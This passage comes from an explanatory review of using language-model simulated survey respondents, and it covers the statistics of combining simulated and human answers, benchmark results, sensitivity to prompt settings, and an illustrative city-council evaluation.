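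σ²(1 + λ²s² − 2λrs) / n.

The variance is smallest when λ = r/s, where it equals σ²(1 − r²)/n. The combined estimate is then as precise as a plain average of n/(1 − r²) interviews.

| Correlation between simulated and real answers | What 1,000 interviews are worth | Margin of error on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 2.7 points |
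| 0.8 | 2,778 | 1.9 points |

Peng and colleagues' digital twins, whose answers had a correlation of 0.2 with people's, would save very few interviews. With a weight of 1, they could even make the estimate less precise. If the standard deviation of the twins' answers were 60% of that of people's answers, the variance of the estimate would rise by 12%, and 1,000 interviews would give only as much precision as 893 interviews without the twins.

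The number of simulated answers matters much less than the correlation. With N simulated answers instead of an unlimited number, r² in the formula becomes r²/(1 + n/N). At a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 simulated answers make 1,000 interviews worth 1,294, close to the maximum of 1,333.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same interviews, and a small sample may give a bad estimate. Mani and colleagues worked out when this makes the corrected figure less precise than the interviews alone. For normally distributed answers, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of interviews. This threshold is about 0.03 with 1,000 interviews, 0.1 with 100 and 0.2 with 27.

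Using the same interviews to choose the weight and to calculate the result also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the interviews in half, choosing the weight on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. With this method, the correlation has to be somewhat higher for the correction to help.

### Planning a study with people and simulated respondents

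Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use this method as the basis for planning studies. They treat human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. A researcher first estimates the correlation between the two, then chooses the mix of interviews and simulated answers that gives the most precision for the money.

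Suppose an interview costs $10, a simulated answer costs 10 cents and the budget is $10,000, enough for 1,000 interviews with no simulation. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.5, the best mix is about 945 interviews and 5,460 simulated answers, including one for each person interviewed. This mix gives the same precision as about 1,190 interviews alone. At a correlation of 0.2, the best mix is equivalent to almost exactly 1,000 interviews, so the simulation adds almost nothing.

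The same approach can apply to randomised experiments. Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies experiments in which researchers have predicted outcomes for every participant but measure the real outcome for only some.

Combining simulated answers with a human sample has brought only small gains so far. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues combined simulated answers with 100 human answers in two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

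Jessica Hullman (2025) argues in *Validating language models as study participants* that modest gains are unsurprising in fields such as psychology, where people's behaviour is hard for any model to predict. If at most about 61% of the variation in people's answers is predictable, as Ahn and colleagues' work suggests, even a perfect twin would make 1,000 interviews no more informative than about 2,560.

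The predictions can also come from an ordinary regression instead of a language model. By the formula above, a regression on the data from Peng and colleagues' studies would make 1,000 interviews worth about 1,099, compared with 1,046 for GPT-4.1. A researcher with 1,000 interviews can train the regression on half of them and use it to predict the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

### Twins that match the average but save no interviews

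In an experiment, a twin can predict the treatment effect correctly without reducing the number of interviews needed, because the interviews already measure the average difference between the conditions. The twin makes that measurement more precise only if it predicts which people will answer unusually high or low for their condition.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 classic experiments from the Twin-2K-500 panel, using the twins that GPT-4.1-mini had simulated for the original data set. The effects below are in standard deviations, and the correlations are between people and their twins within the same condition.

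| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation | Most that 1,000 interviews could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (describing the same outcomes as gains or losses) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 1,000 |
| Anchoring (showing a number before asking for an estimate) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 1,000 |
| Myside bias (judging a case by whose side it favours) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 1,030 |
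| Proportion dominance (weighing the share of people helped over the number) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 1,072 |

The twins reproduced the framing effect well but did not reduce the number of interviews needed. They were most useful in the proportion dominance experiment, even though they got the direction of the effect wrong. This is because interviews can correct an error in the twins' average, but not make up for information the twins lack about individuals. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, which is too low to help even with 1,000 interviews, by Mani and colleagues' rule for normally distributed answers.

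Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. That would require a correlation of about 0.32. At the actual size of the panel's studies, the twins could not do so for any of the 12 experiments in any of 500 repetitions.

The classic experiments may have been an unfair test, because a person's demographics and personality are weak predictors of, for example, how they will respond to an anchor. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated a study of how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where the respondent's own party is clearly relevant. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4.

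Newer models came closer to the human averages in all three model families. GPT-5.4's average error was 23.3 points, about half that of GPT-4.1-mini. But its correlation with individuals' answers was only 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the older model. The simulations reduced the variance by at most 6.9%, using a weight based on the whole human sample. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from smaller samples, the simulated answers often made the results less precise.

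They also measured the models' errors on the people in the party study and used them to correct simulated answers for a different group, the Twin-2K-500 panel. With 500 human answers, the corrected figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini came within 4 points of the original study's results. This is weak evidence for the models, because 500 of the study's 1,056 participants would come close to its results without simulation. For Llama 4 Scout, the corrected figures stayed about 30 points away however many human answers the researchers used. Nobody had asked the panel these questions, so the corrected figures can't be checked against that group's real answers.

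These calculations leave out the cost of the long surveys used to build the twins. A company starting without twins would have to avoid a great many later interviews to recover that cost.

### How many people a model is worth by itself

A company with no human answers to its new question can still use human answers to similar past questions to judge how uncertain the simulation is. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) developed a method for this in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*

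Adding simulated answers narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the model's error. Suppose true support for the charge is 45% and the model's figure is 60%. With 20 simulated answers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 39% to 81%, which includes the true figure. With 100, it runs from about 50% to 70% and no longer includes it.

Huang and colleagues therefore look for the largest number of simulated answers that still gives a reliable interval. They simulate answers to many past questions with known human results, calculate an interval for each question from the first few simulated answers, and add more answers until too many intervals miss the human result. For a 95% interval, the limit is 2.5% of the intervals, which is stricter than 5% because the human results also contain sampling error. After adjusting for extra width built into every interval, they interpret the resulting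 number as the size of the human sample that would be as informative as the model.

On 385 opinion questions from Pew Research Center, GPT-4o's simulated answers were as informative as answers from about 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split question. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate which pupils would answer correctly, every model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so newer models may do better.

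GPT-4o's figure of 58 people measures how far to trust the model when there are no interviews on the new question. The gain in a mixed study is a different measure. There, 1,000 interviews correct the model's bias, and at a correlation of 0.2 the model then adds the equivalent of 42 more interviews.

The method also requires the new question to be a random draw from the same pool as the past ones. A question about a war that began last week is not a random draw from Pew's archive, and the model's training data may include Pew's published results for the older questions. Even when the assumption holds, the intervals are right for only 95% of questions on average, and the company can't tell whether its question is among the other 5%.

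### When exploratory work needs no correction

A researcher doesn't need to correct simulated answers if the final conclusion will rest only on human data, as when they pilot a study with simulated participants and then run it with people. Hullman and colleagues also suggest using simulations to choose which published findings to test again with new participants.

False alarms at this stage still lead to wasted human studies. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui and colleagues' replications, models produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A missed effect is harder to discover. If a simulation ranks the best of 20 leaflets last, a charity that tests only the top five with people will never learn that it rejected the best one.

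Models are most likely to mispredict small effects. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Many effects in social science are small, so a simulated ranking is more useful for dropping clearly weak ideas than for choosing between ideas of similar strength.

In a blog post, Hullman proposes another use that doesn't require the model to imitate people accurately. A researcher can ask the model to invent data sets under different assumptions, such as a leaflet that affects everyone slightly or one that affects a few people a lot. Before paying for interviews, the researcher can run the planned analysis on each data set to see whether it could tell the two cases apart.

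## What a sound evaluation of personas must include

A company that relies on simulated answers without interviewing anyone needs evidence that those answers are accurate enough for its decision. A sound evaluation must meet seven requirements, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the quantity to be estimated and how large an error the decision can tolerate | Judging a figure for renters by the accuracy of the figure for the whole city |
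| Score the personas separately from the answers | Missing two errors that cancel out |
| Use human data that the model cannot have seen | Giving the simulation credit for recalling published results |
| Compare with simple baselines and the test-retest ceiling | Mistaking easy questions for a good model |
| Report subgroups, spread and links between questions as well as toplines | Accepting a correct total made up of wrong parts |
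| Repeat with other prompts, models and dates | Relying on a result that one setting happened to produce |
| Fix the analysis in advance | Picking the version that matches after seeing the human answers |

The quantity to be estimated comes first because it determines which of the other tests matter most. A council that wants to know citywide support can tolerate wrong predictions for individuals if the errors cancel out. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) therefore argues that individual accuracy should not be the main test of a sample meant to represent a population. Choosing a model by individual accuracy could even lead the council to the wrong one, because this test favors models that give typical answers. A campaign deciding which voters to telephone, however, needs individual accuracy most.

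### Finding where an error entered

Survey researchers classify survey errors using an approach called total survey error. *TED-On* (2019), which adapted the approach to data from online platforms, describes two kinds. Representation errors arise when the people who answer differ from the population, and measurement errors arise when the answers differ from what the researcher meant to measure. Both have rough counterparts in simulations.

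| Source of error | In a human survey | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list of phone numbers omits some residents | The census table behind the personas omits foreign residents |
| Sampling | The sample includes too many renters by chance | The same, for personas |
| Nonresponse | People refuse to answer | The model refuses or gives an unusable answer |
| Validity | A question about fairness doesn't measure support | The same |
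| Measurement error | Someone gives a polite answer instead of an honest one | The model gives a stereotyped answer |
| Processing | A clerk records an answer wrongly | A program misreads a written reply |

Suchecki and Florès report that Sen and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to simulations in a framework called TS2E, which traces errors to the stages of a simulation's design. In a case study, they simulated how respondents to the American National Election Studies voted in 2024. Including attitudes such as party and ideology in the persona had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance. This finding is useful for simulating elections, but knowing someone's party is almost enough to predict their vote, so the finding is a weaker guide to questions that don't divide people by party.

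*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also divides a simulation into layers, because an overall score doesn't show which part failed. A researcher can do a simple version of this by running one model on two sets of personas, one copied from real survey respondents and one generated. Suppose 45% of people support the rush-hour charge, and the model produces 50% support with the copied personas and 56% with the generated ones. The model's answers then account for 5 points of the error and the generated personas for 6. If the generated personas had produced 45% instead, the overall result would have matched the real figure only because two five-point errors cancelled out.

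### What the benchmarks compare models with

*SimBench*, by Hu and colleagues, combines 20 data sets with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model predicts what share of a group chose each answer. The score compares that prediction with an even split across the options. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the even split, the score is

100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

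where TVD is total variation distance. (Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average of TVD(P, U) across each data set, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split.)

Suppose 80% of people support a policy and 20% oppose it. Guessing an even split would be off by 30 points, so a model that is off by 18 scores 40, close to the best model's average of 41. The model would get that score whether it put support at 62% or 98%, but a council might act very differently on those two estimates.

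An even split is also an easy baseline to beat, since an old poll on a similar subject would often do better, but ten of the 45 models still scored below zero. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.5. That was better than the base Llama model but only about half the 16.6 scored by Llama's ordinary tuned version, so training on experiments helped less than general tuning on this wider range of tasks.

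Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used more demanding baselines in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They had four models predict real people's answers to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey from those people's demographic details. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The main baseline was a lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with similar demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

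On the American survey, the best language model matched 58.9% of answers, the same as the lookup table. A logistic regression, which also learned from other people's answers, matched 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models matched 17.0% to 24.9% when they gave a single answer, compared with 38.8% for the lookup table.

Exact matches make the second gap look larger than it is, because many of those questions have ten-point scales. Llama 3.3 70B was 14 percentage points behind the lookup table on exact matches, but its answers missed by an average of 1.83 scale points, compared with 1.74 for the table.

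The baselines also had information that a company with a new question would lack. On the World Values Survey, they learned from roughly 700,000 human answers to the same questions. The models added nothing to predictions about individuals in this test, but they may still be useful when no such data exist. Without a test-retest ceiling, it is also unclear how much better any method could have done.

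Both benchmarks use existing surveys, so the models may have seen some of the results in training. Hu and colleagues argue that predicting whole distributions largely avoids this problem, but survey organisations publish those distributions. Chen and colleagues point out that memorised results would improve a model's overall distributions but could not explain its failures with individuals.

A cleaner test fixes the predictions before people answer. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* used a preregistered design of this kind, in which the researchers registered their plans first. The benchmark's respondents must also be real people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that if someone publishes simulated answers as human data and developers train new models on them, the human benchmark will contain model output. Future tests could then miss the faults that current tests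 find.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score unusable answers. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities on the World Values Survey, 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were unusable. Its accuracy was 18% on the usable replies, but 3% if the unusable ones counted as wrong.

### Groups that differ too much in the simulation

Chen and colleagues found that the models came much closer to the overall distribution of answers than to individuals' answers, especially when the models gave probabilities. But they greatly exaggerated differences between groups. In each of seven political categories, from very liberal to very conservative, between 13% and 24% of real Americans had a great deal of confidence in banks. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's answers but up to 67% of the variation in simulated ones.

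A further test measured how this would affect a company looking for the group that holds a view most strongly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving single answers, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The model's answers put the wrong group highest in 50% of comparisons on the first survey and 72% on the second.

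Chance accounts for some of this exaggeration, because the simulated figures come from about 100 personas per question and the human figures from thousands of people. Even if group membership has no effect on the answers, it will appear to explain about (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variation among *n* respondents in *k* groups. For seven groups and 100 respondents, that is 6%, far below 67%. Small samples also widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Picking the wrong group costs a company little if the real groups barely differ.

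The leading models on SimBench scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting one group's answers than when predicting the whole population's. The loss was about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice and about 1 point for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the usual loss may be smaller. But they gave the models only one trait at a time, so they did not test combinations such as older women who rent.

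If the company may later switch models, the evaluation must test subgroup results on each model it might use. Ratto found that models rarely identified which groups differed most, and that two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend changing one demographic detail in a persona while keeping the rest, to measure how much that detail changes the model's responses. This matters most when a company uses simulated people to check another system for bias. If the model produces false differences between groups, or misses real ones, the company could certify an unfair system as fair.

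### How far a researcher's choices can change the result

Every simulation requires choices about the model, the temperature, the persona's details and whether to ask questions together or separately. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested 252 combinations of such choices. Each combination simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on racial preferences and one on the belief that people get what they deserve.

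The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real participants and from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. The figures below come from GPT-3.5 runs that used the same detailed personas and questions and differed only in temperature.

| Temperature | Correlation between the two scales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |
| Real participants | 0.26 |

A sample of 85 people is a noisy benchmark. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations' typical error was almost the same, at 0.26. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation matched one half of the participants more closely than the other half did. With so many simulations to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find one that appears more accurate than a human sample.

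Cummins also reran a test from *Out of One, Many* of how attitudes and background relate to one another, using 500 of the original survey's respondents and 66 versions of the simulation. The test measures how strongly each pair of survey items is associated, both among people and in the simulation, then correlates the two sets of figures. The original GPT-3 result was 0.72. The new results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, and 13 versions produced too few usable answers to score, partly because models refused to predict someone's race, age or gender. A researcher using reasonable settings could therefore have reported either a success or a failure.

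The version that did best in the second study was among the worse ones at recovering the correlation in the first, so researchers can't rely on settings that worked elsewhere. Newer models were not reliably better.

Cummins recommends choosing the settings on one part of the human data and testing them on another. If each of ten independent versions has a 20% chance of matching the human data by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In the 85-person study, the version that worked best on one half gave a correlation of 0.17, matching the human figure. On the other half, it gave −0.02, against a human figure of 0.36. In the larger study, the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method therefore needs enough people in both halves, and the researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as a match.

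Small changes can have even larger effects when simulated people interact. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ferrara, 2026) tested a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Minor changes to the persona's format and the wording of the instructions shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The change that had this effect on one leading model shifted another's rate by only one point, so researchers have to repeat the check for each model.

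A few extra runs can show how much a survey simulation's answers change when the options are reordered or the prompt is simply repeated. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the American survey, which changed 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 11% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Repeating the same prompt changed 1% and 3%, respectively. Bang and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of a simulated population also report how consistently its members answer when asked again. A consistent simulation can still be wrong, as the plant-based meat study described by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break showed over three weekly rounds.

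### An invented evaluation

Suppose the council in the invented city wants to pay for cheaper buses with the rush-hour charge, a levy on workplace parking, or both. A company offers to simulate residents' views. The council will send renters and owners separate leaflets if the two groups' support for the charge differs by more than 40 points. It will go ahead only if most residents accept at least one of the measures.

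Before collecting any human answers, the council and the company write down the questions, the main prompt, five alternative prompts and the largest errors they will accept. The company then hands over its results, and the council surveys a random sample of 500 renters and 500 owners, which matches their shares of the population. The council uses a two-year-old survey about a similar scheme as a simple baseline.

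The personas pass the check against the census, because each combination of age and housing is within one percentage point of its census share.

| | Simulation | New survey | Largest acceptable error | Old survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the charge | 46% | 45% | 5 points | 49% |
| Support for the parking levy | 41% | 40% | 5 points | 44% |
| Gap between renters and owners on the charge | 68 points | 30 points | 10 points | 26 points |
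| Accept at least one measure | 49% | 63% | 5 points | 60% |

The simulation is within one point on both topline results and is more accurate than the old survey. The company could truthfully advertise that its results came within one point of a real poll.

But the simulation fails on subgroups. Simulated support for the charge is 80% among renters and 12% among owners, compared with 60% and 30% in the survey. The simulation also overstates the link between the two questions, since 38% of simulated residents support both measures, compared with 22% of real ones. The share who support at least one measure is the sum of the two overall support rates minus the share who support both, which is 46 + 41 − 38 = 49% in the simulation and 45 + 40 − 22 = 63% in the survey.

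If the council had relied on the simulation, it would have sent separate leaflets unnecessarily and dropped a plan that most residents would accept in some form. The new survey's margin of error is about 6 points for the gap and 3 points for the last row, too small to explain either failure. The five alternative prompts give gaps of 55 to 74 points, so the main prompt's result was not a fluke.

Since the personas passed, the company should look for the fault in how the model answers. It could, for example, ask the model for probabilities instead of single answers. It would then need a new human sample to test the revised version, because it would have used the current sample to decide what to change. The council doesn't need a test-retest ceiling, because it isn't predicting individuals. It might still consider using the simulation to estimate toplines on similar transport measures, but two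 close matches are not much evidence.

### What professional rules require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to describe how they produced AI-generated data. These descriptions help other researchers repeat a simulation, but a company could fully describe the simulation above and still mislead the council about renters and owners. A description of the final prompt also doesn't show how many other prompts the company tried. A buyer should ask for the results of every version, along with the human data used to test them.

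AAPOR's task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* covers AI use from writing questions to publishing results. It assesses the benefits and risks in terms of total survey error and the protection of human participants. A buyer can use total survey error to list what could go wrong, but how much error is acceptable depends on the decision the results will inform.

Hu and colleagues also warn that replacing people with simulations can take away marginalised communities' chance to influence decisions that affect them. Making a simulation more accurate would not solve this problem, even if it met all seven requirements.

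### When validation costs as much as a survey

Cummins raises the objection that a researcher who has to collect human answers and compare many settings before trusting a simulation could just survey people instead. The objection holds for a question that a company will ask only once, because a human sample large enough to check the simulation's answer also provides the answer. The simulation is then most useful for making the estimate from that sample slightly more precise through statistical correction.

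Validating a simulation can cost more than running the survey it replaces. A poll of 1,000 people is enough for overall results, but it includes only about 100 members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so the margin of error for that group is about 10 points. Checking the simulation for that group to within 3 points would require surveying about 1,000 of its members.

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, proposes much cheaper quality checks for the early stages of a project, before researchers pay for survey data. Without interviewing anyone, a company can also compare its personas with census tables, reverse the order of the answer options or repeat the simulation. Failing such a check is a good reason to reject a simulation, but passing doesn't show that its answers match people's.

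The objection is weakest when one validation covers many later uses. In the earlier example, a company surveys people about a random 40 of its 200 product descriptions. At $600 each, this costs $24,000 instead of $120,000. If the simulation is accurate enough on those 40, the company can use it for the other 160 and save up to $96,000, minus the cost of the simulation. If it isn't, the company would have needed the 40 human results anyway, so it has lost only the cost of the simulation. But the company would need to test the simulation again for a new kind of product, a different group of customers or a change of model.
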